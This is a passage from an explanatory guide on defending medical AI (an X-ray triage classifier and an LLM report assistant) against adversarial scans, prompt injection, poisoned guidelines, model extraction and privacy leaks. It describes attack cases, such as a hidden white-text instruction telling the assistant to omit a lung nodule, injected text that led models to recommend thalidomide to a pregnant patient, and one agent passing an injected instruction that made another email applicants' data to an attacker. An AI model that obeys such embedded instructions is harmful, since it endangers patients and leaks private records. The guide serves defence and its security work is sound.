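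The maximum covers every allowed change δ, for example every change of at most two grey levels per pixel. In practice, the company's engineers would proceed as follows:

1. They take a small batch of labelled scans.
2. For each scan, the software searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. It moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any pixel that has gone over the limit, and repeats this several times.
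3. The software adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered scans, which keep their original labels.
4. It moves on to the next batch and searches again, because the model has changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst.

The search in the second step finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training gives no guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call it the most successful defence of its kind at the time, but add that a tester can conclude only that a particular attack failed.

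Each round of the search also takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten rounds, training takes roughly 11 times as much. Raff and colleagues put the total at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation, presumably counting larger networks and longer training. The company would need this extra computation at every retraining, though the finished classifier processes a scan as quickly as before.

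#### Choosing the allowed change

If the limit is too low, an attacker can exceed it, but if it is too high, the altered scan's original label may no longer be correct. The edge of a collapsed lung can be a thin, faint line, and if a change is large enough to erase it, a radiologist would also call the scan normal. Training the classifier to label that scan "urgent" would teach it to raise false alarms.

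*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) treats the removal or addition of disease signs as a separate type of manipulation. Adversarial training does not help against it, because the image no longer contains the evidence the classifier needs. A radiologist should therefore look at examples at the proposed limit before the company adopts it.

### Does accuracy have to fall?

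Models that resist attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues described the loss of accuracy from general-purpose defences as material. In medicine this raises an ethical problem, because protecting a few patients from an attacker could mean more wrong answers for everyone else.

Nolte and colleagues cite research on both sides of whether making a model more robust must reduce its accuracy. Work by Zhang, Tsipras, Rade and their co-authors found that it did, while Yang, Raghunathan and their co-authors believe that a model can be both robust and accurate.

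One argument that robustness must reduce accuracy is that ordinary models rely partly on faint clues. Suppose the visible edge of the lung is enough to identify 440 of the 500 urgent scans, and hundreds of faint differences in texture help the classifier find another 10. An attacker can reverse all the texture clues with changes that nobody would notice. A robust classifier has to ignore those clues, so it finds 440 urgent scans instead of 450.

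Those who think a model can be both accurate and robust have a geometric argument. If every urgent scan differs from every non-urgent one by more than twice the change an attacker is allowed to make, some classifier can label all of them correctly and keep its answers under attack. Any accuracy lost in making a model robust would then come from too little data or poor training methods, and researchers could hope to recover it.

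The assumption that images with different labels clearly differ is more plausible for photographs of cats and lorries than for chest X-rays. Even specialists disagree about some scans, so two nearly identical scans may have different labels. No classifier can label both correctly and also resist small changes to its input. Making a model robust therefore seems likely to reduce its accuracy on borderline scans, even if better methods eliminate this loss elsewhere. An attacker may prefer borderline scans anyway, because a human reviewer would find a wrong answer less surprising.

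Nolte and colleagues described the debate as ongoing in 2025, so the company has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own scans. A draft standard from ISO (2025) suggests measuring resistance as the share of inputs that a model misclassifies when they are altered by up to a fixed amount, and requires developers to set robustness thresholds before the assessment. The company should publish this result next to the ordinary accuracy, since a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

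#### How much accuracy is worth giving up

Raff and colleagues offer a simple break-even rule, in which *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy lost by using a robust model instead. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against the robust one. In the simplest case, they also assume that all errors are equally serious.

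The ordinary model is then wrong on every attacked input and on its usual share of the rest, so its error rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*), or 1 − *A* + *Ap*. The robust model's error rate is 1 − *A* + *z*, so the two are equal when *z* = *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on unattacked inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the cost of training it.

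The X-ray company doesn't know *p*, but it can calculate the value at which hardening would break even. Its classifier finds 90% of urgent scans, and hardening would make it miss 10 more of the 500, a drop of 2 percentage points. The break-even *p* is 0.02/0.90, or about 2.2%, which means that someone would have to alter 11 urgent scans every month. That seems very high for a system that sorts a hospital's own scans.

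The rule has two weaknesses. It assumes a steady rate of attacks, while a real attacker might do nothing for years and then alter 20 scans in a week. It also assumes that accidental errors and errors caused by attacks do equal harm, which is unrealistic in lending, where an honest borrower may repay a loan that the model wrongly approved but a fraudster moves the money abroad. The rule suits the X-ray classifier better, because a patient with a collapsed lung suffers the same harm whether the classifier missed it by accident or because of an attack.

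### Randomised smoothing

A better attack may still succeed against a model that has had adversarial training. Randomised smoothing can rule out successful attacks up to a certain size. With this method, the company makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the majority answer.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ for each pixel. Suppose the classifier answers "urgent" on at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority answer stays "urgent" for every altered scan whose distance from the original is less than

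*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The distance is the straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

#### Why the formula holds

The noisy copies of the original scan form a cloud around it. If an attacker changes the scan by a vector δ of length *d*, the noisy copies of the altered scan form an identical cloud, shifted by *d*.

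1. Nobody knows exactly where the classifier switches from "urgent" to "not urgent", so the proof assumes the worst arrangement that still gives "urgent" a share *p* of the first cloud.
2. The worst arrangement puts "not urgent" where the second cloud is densest compared with the first. That ratio rises steadily in the direction of the shift, so the worst boundary is a flat surface at right angles to it.
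3. Only the position along that direction now matters. In the first cloud, it follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. For "urgent" to have a share *p*, the boundary must lie at σΦ⁻¹(*p*).
4. In the second cloud, the bell curve is centred on *d*. The share of "urgent" answers below the same boundary is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).
5. "Urgent" keeps its majority if this share is more than one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ must be greater than 0, so *d* must be less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

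The proof does not depend on how the classifier works internally, so it applies to networks of any size. It also holds against an attacker who knows every detail of the defence.

#### How small the guaranteed change is

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over a 224 by 224 greyscale scan can alter each pixel by 0.58/224, or about 0.0026, which is about two thirds of one grey level. The attacker could instead change 100 pixels by almost 15 levels each.

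A change of 0.02 to every pixel, the limit in the chest X-ray experiment, has a length of 4.48 on such a scan, nearly eight times the guaranteed distance. The classifier might still withstand a change that large, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

A larger σ extends the distance but makes the scans harder to read. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

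| Distance | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and guaranteed at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Choosing between urgent and not urgent is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories, so the figures for X-rays would differ. The company would have to train the classifier on noisy scans, as Cohen and colleagues did with photographs, and check whether it can still find a faint lung edge under the noise.

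#### Estimating the vote

The company can't test every noisy copy, so it has to estimate *p* from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a distance. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 scans a month would keep one machine busy for almost 13 days. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same answer, the certified distance for σ = 0.25 would be only about 0.95.

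Getting an answer without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The X-ray company could send scans that get no answer straight to a radiologist. An attacker could deliberately cause many more of these, but that would move scans to the front of the queue rather than hide them.

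#### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but the answer may be wrong. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung on the original scan, its answer of "not urgent" may still be certified. The company therefore has to count only correct answers when it reports certified accuracy, and it can identify those on labelled test scans but not on a new patient's scan.

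The certificate also covers only changes shorter than *R*. Rotating a scan by a few degrees hardly alters its appearance but can greatly change thousands of pixels. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotation to a carefully chosen angle can fool modern networks. A physical object in front of the detector can also produce a change longer than *R*. If it turns a square of 20 by 20 pixels from black to white, the change has a length of 20, more than 30 times the guaranteed 0.58.

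*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites separate robustness certificates for patches and for image transformations. Each certificate covers only its own type of change. A company that wants protection against rotations should therefore ask a supplier that advertises "certified robustness" which certificate it means.

### Checking the input and protecting its route

Input checks test a scan for signs of manipulation before the classifier processes it. Some compare the scan's statistics with those of normal scans, and others compare its anatomy with the patient's earlier images. Comparing anatomy would catch an X-ray swapped in from another patient, but not an adversarial example, which leaves the anatomy unchanged.

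*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* tested detectors on cancer images, but with only one network and one broad class of attack. It describes an arms race between attackers and defenders. Attackers often win this race. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that its methods defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference.

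Radiologists do not reliably detect tampering either. According to the law firm Reed Smith, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* used falsified mammograms and found that individual radiologists' accuracy in judging whether images were authentic ranged from 29% to 71%.

#### Signing images at the scanner

Secure transfer prevents the alteration instead of relying on traces of it in the image. In both articles, Finlayson and colleagues propose that the imaging device store a hash of each image at capture. The hospital can later compare it with the hash of the image that reached the algorithm. Like the hospitals' exports of training images, the hash needs a digital signature, and the signing key must stay inside the scanner.

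The route scans take to the model needs protection because hospitals often trust their own networks too much. AuntMinnie's *AI-cyberterrorism in radiology* compares hospital IT to a fortress with strong outer walls but only loose control inside, and mentions that someone could reach a scanner at night, when security is understaffed. An expert quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA, Experts Warn of Danger from Malicious Use of AI* identifies the picture archive, where hospitals store scans, as the place where someone could manipulate them.

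A signature can't reveal manipulation that happened before capture. If someone sticks an adversarial patch on the lens of an eye camera, the camera will sign the manipulated image. Old equipment is another obstacle, since changes to health systems can be slow and expensive. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues cite an estimate that one change of diagnostic codes took up to 15 years and cost major US health centres up to $20 million each. The company could install a small signing computer next to each old scanner, but the cable between them would remain exposed to tampering.

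| Measure | Threat stopped | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Swapped images and known types of manipulation | Low computing cost; staff must review false alarms | Tests on particular attacks, which a new attack may defeat |
| Signing at the scanner | Any alteration between capture and classifier | New equipment, key management, work in every hospital | Well-understood cryptography, if the keys stay secret |
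| Adversarial training | Small changes like those used in training, whoever makes them | At least several times the training cost; usually some accuracy | Many experiments but no guarantee |
| Randomised smoothing | Every change shorter than *R* | Many readings per scan; often a large loss of accuracy | Mathematical proof, with a small chance of sampling error |

### When to secure the route first

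The X-ray company should start by securing the route scans take from the scanner to the classifier. Anyone who can alter the pixels of a stored scan can probably also replace it with a healthy person's scan or paint over the collapsed lung. A hardened classifier would correctly read the false image as "not urgent", so the attack would still succeed. Signing each scan at the scanner exposes all three attacks without reducing the classifier's accuracy. It also catches an altered file uploaded by an employee with a valid account, because the employee doesn't have the scanner's key.

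Some scans will arrive without a signature, for example on a disc from another hospital. If there are 200 of these a month, the hospital can put them all at the front of the radiologists' queue, whatever the classifier outputs. An attacker who removes a signature then only gets the scan read sooner.

Hardening the model is still useful as a second layer. If adversarial training with a small perturbation limit makes the model miss only one or two more urgent scans a month, the company might accept that in return for protection when a signing key leaks. The AI Act doesn't prescribe adversarial training, but a company that relies mainly on signatures should be able to defend its choice with an end-to-end test.

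Checking signatures is not enough when the person who supplies the input also profits from the answer. A clinic that wants an insurer's approval can choose the camera angle or tamper with the lens, and every signature will still be valid. The insurer then needs a model that tolerates such changes, or a second examination by someone the clinic doesn't employ.

Lenders can get account data directly from an applicant's bank, which prevents forged statements. But an applicant who splits one debt across two accounts has supplied only true information, so the lender has to build a model that gives the same score whether the debt is in one account or two.

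## Limiting leaks and damage in the running system

Signed scans and a hardened classifier make a successful attack less likely but don't rule one out, so the X-ray company has to design the rest of the product assuming that someone will occasionally fool its models. When that happens, the harm depends on which records the model can open, what it can send or change, how much its answers reveal, and whether the hospital can work without it. The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC covers part of this work under the heading "impact limitation".

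The report assistant needs such limits most, because a language model can't reliably tell its developer's instructions from the text it processes.

### Why a language model mixes up instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says language models may never get an equally complete fix.

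A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. The company can put a warning above the referral letter telling the model not to follow any instructions in it. But the warning consists of tokens too, and the model has only learned how much weight to give it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated them reliably and remained highly useful.

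*ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model itself. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates these numbers for every token that counts as data, so the same word has different numbers in a letter and in an instruction. The modified models separated data from instructions better, even without special safety training. They still have to learn what the difference means, so the method improves the separation but doesn't guarantee it.

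David C concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection and manage the risk that remains. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate that remaining risk.

### A hostile sentence in a referral letter

Suppose a clerk imports a referral letter containing a hidden instruction in white text for the AI assistant to leave out a lung nodule. The patient file also holds an earlier CT report that mentions the nodule. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify imported notes and external documents as a route for such attacks in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.

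When the radiologist asks for a draft, the software combines the company's instructions, the letter, the CT report and the laboratory results into one prompt. If the model follows the white sentence, the draft omits the nodule, even though the CT report is in the same prompt.

The harm so far is one incomplete draft. If the assistant could search every patient's record and send email, a similar sentence could make it send other people's diagnoses outside the hospital. If it could change appointments, the sentence could make it cancel the follow-up scan. Neither attack would take more skill, because the added harm comes from the assistant's extra permissions.

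### Trained refusal and input filters

Model developers train their models to ignore injected instructions, with mixed success. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated consultations with three small commercial models. Injected instructions produced unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 trials. In a smaller experiment in October 2025, three flagship models recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 trials. The researchers inserted the instructions into the user's messages, so the results may differ when the instructions are in a document such as a referral letter.

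Some newer models do much better on standard tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested each of five models against 949 attacks hidden in documents, messages and other data. Without added defences, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. They caution that stronger attacks might work on GPT-5.5, since a large public competition produced successful attacks against every frontier model it included. The X-ray company also can't inspect how a supplier trained its model, and the next version may behave differently.

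An input filter looks for hostile text before the assistant processes a document. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks tailored to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Filters could work poorly in a hospital because legitimate referral letters contain many instructions, such as a request not to use a contrast agent. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, as David C points out, because an attacker can always reword the sentence.

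### Restricting what the assistant can do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter rule. Once a model has read untrusted text, meaning anything an outsider could have written, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

The simplest way to apply the rule is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. David C passes on a guideline that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The doctor who sent the referral letter can't open other patients' files at the hospital, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while processing the letter. For drafting, it needs to read one patient's file and save one draft. The company should enforce these limits in the hospital's access controls,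 because an attacker might override an instruction in the prompt.

Least privilege doesn't protect the draft itself, which the assistant must be able to write. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns that restrict how untrusted text can influence an assistant's work:

| Pattern | Rule | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the request itself is hostile |
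| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Falsify the content that the actions handle |
| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about that one document |
| Dual model | One model plans and never sees untrusted text; another reads it and can't act | Falsify what the second model extracts |
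| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any document is opened | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that came before |

Their ten case studies weigh security against usefulness by argument, so the patterns' actual cost has to come from experiments.

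#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), combines the dual-model pattern with a complete program. The report assistant could use it as follows:

1. The radiologist asks for a draft. A planning model sees this request and a description of the available functions but none of the patient's documents. It writes a program that opens the letter, extracts the reason for the examination, opens the earlier reports, lists their findings and saves a draft.
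2. Ordinary software runs the program. Whenever a step involves interpreting text, the software passes the text to a second, quarantined model that can't call any function.
3. The software tracks where each value came from and checks the company's security rules before each function call. One rule might allow text from a patient file into the draft but never into an email.

The white sentence reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such designs formally and reaches the same conclusion, but notes that an injection can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses.

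A wrong answer can also change which of its existing steps a program runs. If the program alerts the cancer clinic only when an earlier report mentions cancer, a wrong answer can suppress the alert. Alerts can also leak information, because anyone who sees whether one went out learns something about the report.

#### Measured security and lost usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose team includes one of CaMeL's designers, measured the most favourable results for it. Averaged over five models, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

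Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the referral letter mentions an operation at another hospital, an ordinary assistant can look for that hospital's report, but a CaMeL program does so only if the plan already includes that step. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or prompt-based defences, because it has to generate longer programs.

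Two later comparisons are less favourable. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks because none from an existing set succeeded, even without a defence. CaMeL let the fewest new attacks succeed but completed little ordinary work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control modelled on CaMeL and another called Progent, which limits an assistant's privileges. Neither clearly reduced attacks.

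| Test | Defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on other tasks |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% usefulness |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | PromptArmor, a filter | 17.5% → 7.5% | 90% usefulness |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | DeBERTa, a filter | 17.5% → 7.5% | 40% usefulness |
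| *INFUSE* | CaMeL-style control | No clear change | Smaller loss than with Progent |
| *INFUSE* | Progent | No clear change | Down by 64–75% on three of four models |

The difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be only one successful attack versus three, since every figure in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. The *INFUSE* results apply only to its own adaptations, which controlled an assistant that runs shell commands. A fixed plan probably protects less there, because one permitted step, "run a command", can do almost anything. The report assistant has a few narrow functions, which suits CaMeL better.

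Another result in *AutoDojo* supports giving the assistant a narrow task. In its banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the assistant and 13.9% when the user fully specified the task.

#### When one assistant passes text to another

A hospital might connect the report assistant to a second AI agent that books appointments. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes a request to another, even if both use it. In their experiment, a coordinating agent fetched job applications from a database and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile sentence, which the coordinating agent treated as data but copied into its request. The notification agent treated the sentence as an instruction from its user and also emailed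 the applicants' details to the attacker.

The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have software block any instruction that contains text from a document. With this change, none of the tested attacks succeeded, though the agents completed on average 3.2 percentage points fewer of the industrial tasks than with ordinary CaMeL. The X-ray company should therefore treat a new connection between agents as a change to the threat model, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

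#### Keeping the nodule in the draft

CaMeL protects better against stolen records than against an omitted nodule, because leaving out a finding requires no forbidden action. Falsifying content may also be the easiest attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested hostile text in industrial documents, including those for quality-control inspection, which drug plants also carry out. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Attempts to falsify content had the highest success rate in every task, from 74% to 97%.

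The company can keep the nodule from being left out of the draft by having a separate model run read each document. The run that reads the letter fills in a form with fixed choices for symptoms and earlier operations, and no free text. The run that reads the CT report lists its findings and never sees the letter. Ordinary software then checks that every listed finding appears in the draft. The white sentence could still cause false entries on the form, but its writer could have done that with an ordinary lie in the letter.

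This design can lose useful information from honest letters, because a form with fixed choices may have no place for a doctor's remark that the patient's cough changed after a trip abroad. The company could show the original letter beside the draft so that the radiologist can read it directly. A hostile sentence in the CT report could still hide the nodule, so reports from outside the hospital need more care than the hospital's own.

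### Poisoned retrieval

The assistant may also retrieve passages from a collection of medical guidelines. An attacker could mislead the assistant by adding a false guideline to the collection, such as a statement that nodules below a certain size need no follow-up. A filter that searches for instructions will probably miss the statement because it contains no commands and looks like ordinary medical text.

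*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents 9,697 medical test cases, some of which contain poisoned documents. A language model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, though other models sometimes gave different ratings in cases with poisoned documents. Poisoned documents led to a larger share of moderately harmful answers and a smaller share of severe ones than hostile instructions in the user's question did. Defences that lowered the total number of harmful answers didn't always lower the number of severe ones, so a company that counts only successful attacks could choose the wrong defence.

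In these tests, the poisoned document had already reached the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that in practice the system has to retrieve the planted text first. The company can therefore protect the collection much as it protects training data, with approved sources, signatures and a named editor for every addition. If the assistant also shows the passage it relied on and its source, a radiologist may notice an unfamiliar guideline. Removing a false guideline is easier than removing poisoned training data because the company doesn't have to retrain the model, but someone still has to find the reports the guideline influenced.

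### What the models' answers reveal

Limits on the assistant's actions don't prevent leaks through the answers. In membership inference, an attacker who has a patient's scan can train comparison models on similar images, some with that scan and some without it, and check which group the real classifier's score for the scan resembles. A match with the models trained on the scan suggests that it was in the real classifier's training data.

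In model inversion, the attacker adjusts an artificial input until the model assigns it to a chosen category with high confidence. In face recognition, a category may be a single person, so the result can resemble that person's face. The X-ray classifier's "urgent" category covers about 10,000 training images from many patients, so the result would at most resemble a typical urgent scan, which would identify nobody. The assistant poses a greater privacy risk if the company fine-tunes it on old reports, since language models can memorise unusual passages and repeat them word for word. Removing names first helps, but a rare diagnosis and a date may still identify a patient.

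Model extraction is easiest to see with the simple classifier that multiplies each of 50,176 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. The weights and one constant make 50,177 unknowns. Each exact score gives the attacker one equation, so 50,177 suitable images are enough to calculate every weight and the constant. A deep network's weights are harder to calculate, but an attacker can train another network on its answers until the two usually agree.

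The attacker can then use the copy to practice evasion, testing thousands of altered scans without the company seeing them and submitting only the best one to the real classifier. In the chest X-ray experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, changes prepared on a model that was only similar to the target usually fooled the target too.

A language model can also reveal its hidden instructions. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment on ten models in which conversations over several turns raised the average success rate of attacks to extract these instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%. They advise developers to keep passwords and patient data out of the instructions and to keep each user's session memory separate from other users'.

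#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method *M* with random steps is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

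A small ε (epsilon) means the model would probably have turned out much the same without the record. Many practical methods add a tiny number δ to the right-hand side, which allows the limit to fail with very small probability.

The value of ε also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds that a scan was in the training data can raise those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, and so can guess correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. For ε = 0.2, that is 1.22/2.22, or 55%, the limit in the company's threat table. For ε = 1 it is 73%, and for ε = 8 it is 99.97%.

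These figures apply to each image rather than each patient. If a patient has five X-rays in the training data, the effects add up to an ε of 1, and the limit for that patient rises from 55% to 73%. When a supplier advertises a value of ε, the company should ask what counts as a record.

To train a network this way, the software caps how far each image can move the model's parameters in a step and then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, especially for rare conditions. Similarly, when a standard method adds noise to a published count at ε = 0.2, the count is off by an average of 5. That hardly matters for the 10,000 urgent images, but it could turn a count of 6 for a rare condition into 1 or 11. In training, noise that hides one patient's contribution can also hide patterns that appear in only a few patients.

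Developers of deep networks often accept an ε of several units because smaller values reduce accuracy too much. The formal limit on membership inference is then very weak, though real attacks are usually much less successful than it allows. The X-ray company rated this threat as low priority, so it would be wrong to lower ε if that meant missing urgent scans more often. It might decide differently for a model trained on a rare-disease study.

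The same formula limits the effect of a few poisoned training records. If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misses a particular scan, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 1.22% at ε = 0.2. Ten can raise it to at most 7.4%, because the factor is now e² (ten times 0.2 is 2). With 25 records, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so differential privacy guarantees no protection against a hospital export with hundreds of false records.

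#### Query limits and less detailed answers

The company can slow extraction by limiting how many scans each account may submit per day. An average hospital sends about 28 a day, so a limit of 60 would rarely block legitimate scans. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example would then need 17 days, or less with several accounts. A limit on near-identical images might work better, since no patient needs 50 almost identical chest X-rays in a day. However, an attacker can vary the images to avoid this limit.

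Hiding the exact score helps in a similar way. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while "urgent" or "not urgent" carries at most one. An attacker can make up for this with more queries. Radiologists may also want the score, because a case scored 0.98 is likely more urgent than one scored 0.51. One compromise is to show the score on the radiologist's screen and leave it out of the interface for other software.

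Neither measure helps once someone has a copy of the model, because the attacker no longer needs the real one to prepare an attack.

### What the hospital does without the classifier

The hospital may have to switch off the classifier because of a suspected attack, a failed server or an order from the company. While it is off, the radiologists can still read every scan, but urgent ones no longer move to the front of the queue.

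The required four-hour limit on reading time then becomes the patients' main protection, and the hospital can work out when it might miss that limit. A radiologist who also has other work might read five chest X-rays an hour. With 12 scans waiting, the radiologist finishes the last one in about two and a half hours. With 25 waiting after a night without a radiologist, the last one takes five hours, an hour over the limit. The fallback plan could require a second radiologist as soon as 20 scans are waiting.

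A simple rule can restore some of the lost prioritization. If scans from the emergency department and intensive care make up 30% of the total but contain 350 of the 500 urgent cases, reading them first brings most urgent patients forward. Nobody can defeat this rule by altering pixels, though in normal conditions it is worse than the classifier, which finds 450 of the urgent cases.

The plan should also specify who can switch off the classifier at night and how staff will learn that the order of the queue has changed. A radiologist who doesn't know about the change may assume the scans at the back can wait. Staff need to practise the plan occasionally, because a team that has relied on the classifier for years may have forgotten how to work without it.

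If the assistant is unavailable, staff can fall back on writing reports by hand, which takes longer but needs no new equipment. Attackers might try to force this fallback by overloading the assistant. Goh and colleagues give the example of repeatedly requesting an extremely detailed report on the same scan, and recommend limiting requests and prioritizing essential services.

#### Why a second copy doesn't help against attacks

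Two servers running the same classifier protect well against hardware faults. If each server is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. This calculation doesn't apply to adversarial scans, because both copies do the same arithmetic and so misclassify the same scans.

The problem also affects language models that check each other. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid instructions in medical images to make models overlook tumours. The share of lesions that GPT-4o missed rose from 22% to 89%. They then told a second instance of the same model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this failed for three of the four models they tested. All four models are from 2024, so the rates are outdated, but a second instance of a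 newer model will still share the first one's weaknesses.

A backup should therefore differ from the main system in whatever the attacker exploits. Last month's version of the classifier can replace a tampered file, but it would probably misclassify an adversarial scan too, because the company trained both versions on nearly the same images. A model from another supplier is better, although adversarial examples often work on several models. The rule about emergency patients differs most, because it doesn't use the image.

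### When human review misses an attack

Human approval works best for a few actions with serious consequences. Goh and colleagues describe a discharge assistant that may prepare a medication change but can't enter it until a clinician approves. If the report assistant asked for approval every time it opened a document, staff would get 168 requests a day (six documents for each of 28 reports). They would soon approve requests without reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers can become a safety risk themselves. A single approval, when the radiologist signs the report, is more likely to get proper attention.

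Even a careful reviewer can't detect an attack without independent information. The draft without the nodule reads well, and the letter looks harmless because its hostile sentence is in white type. A radiologist who sees only these two documents would reasonably approve the draft. To notice the omission, they have to look at the scan or the earlier CT report.

A radiologist who reads the assistant's draft before looking at the scan may look mainly for the findings it mentions. The company can have the software hide the draft until the radiologist has looked at the scan and noted the main findings, then highlight any differences between the notes and the draft. This uses some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

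The company's threat table allows at most 1 in 100 planted instructions to remove a finding from the draft. If radiologists miss 1 in 10 of these omissions, at most 1 in 1,000 attacks will succeed, provided the two failures are independent. However, an attacker who can choose the patient will prefer a small, faint nodule that a radiologist is also likely to overlook, so the true rate could be close to 1 in 100. The company should base its claim on the 1 in 100 figure until it has measured how often radiologists catch omissions of faint nodules.

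## Testing resistance to attack

The X-ray company has set a limit for each threat. For example, an attacker must not be able to hide more than 10% of the urgent scans that the classifier would normally flag. Somebody has to attack the system to find out whether it meets such a limit, because random testing can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

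### Fixing the version and describing the attacker

A test result applies to one version of a system. The company therefore records the hash of the model file, the threshold for "urgent", the image conversion software and any checks that run before the classifier, and changes none of them until the test is over. It should test the version that hospitals will run. ISO/IEC warns in *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, that adapting a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and thus its robustness.

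The company then writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. For the altered scans, the goal is to keep an urgent scan from reaching the front of the queue. False alarms do less harm, so the company tests for them separately.

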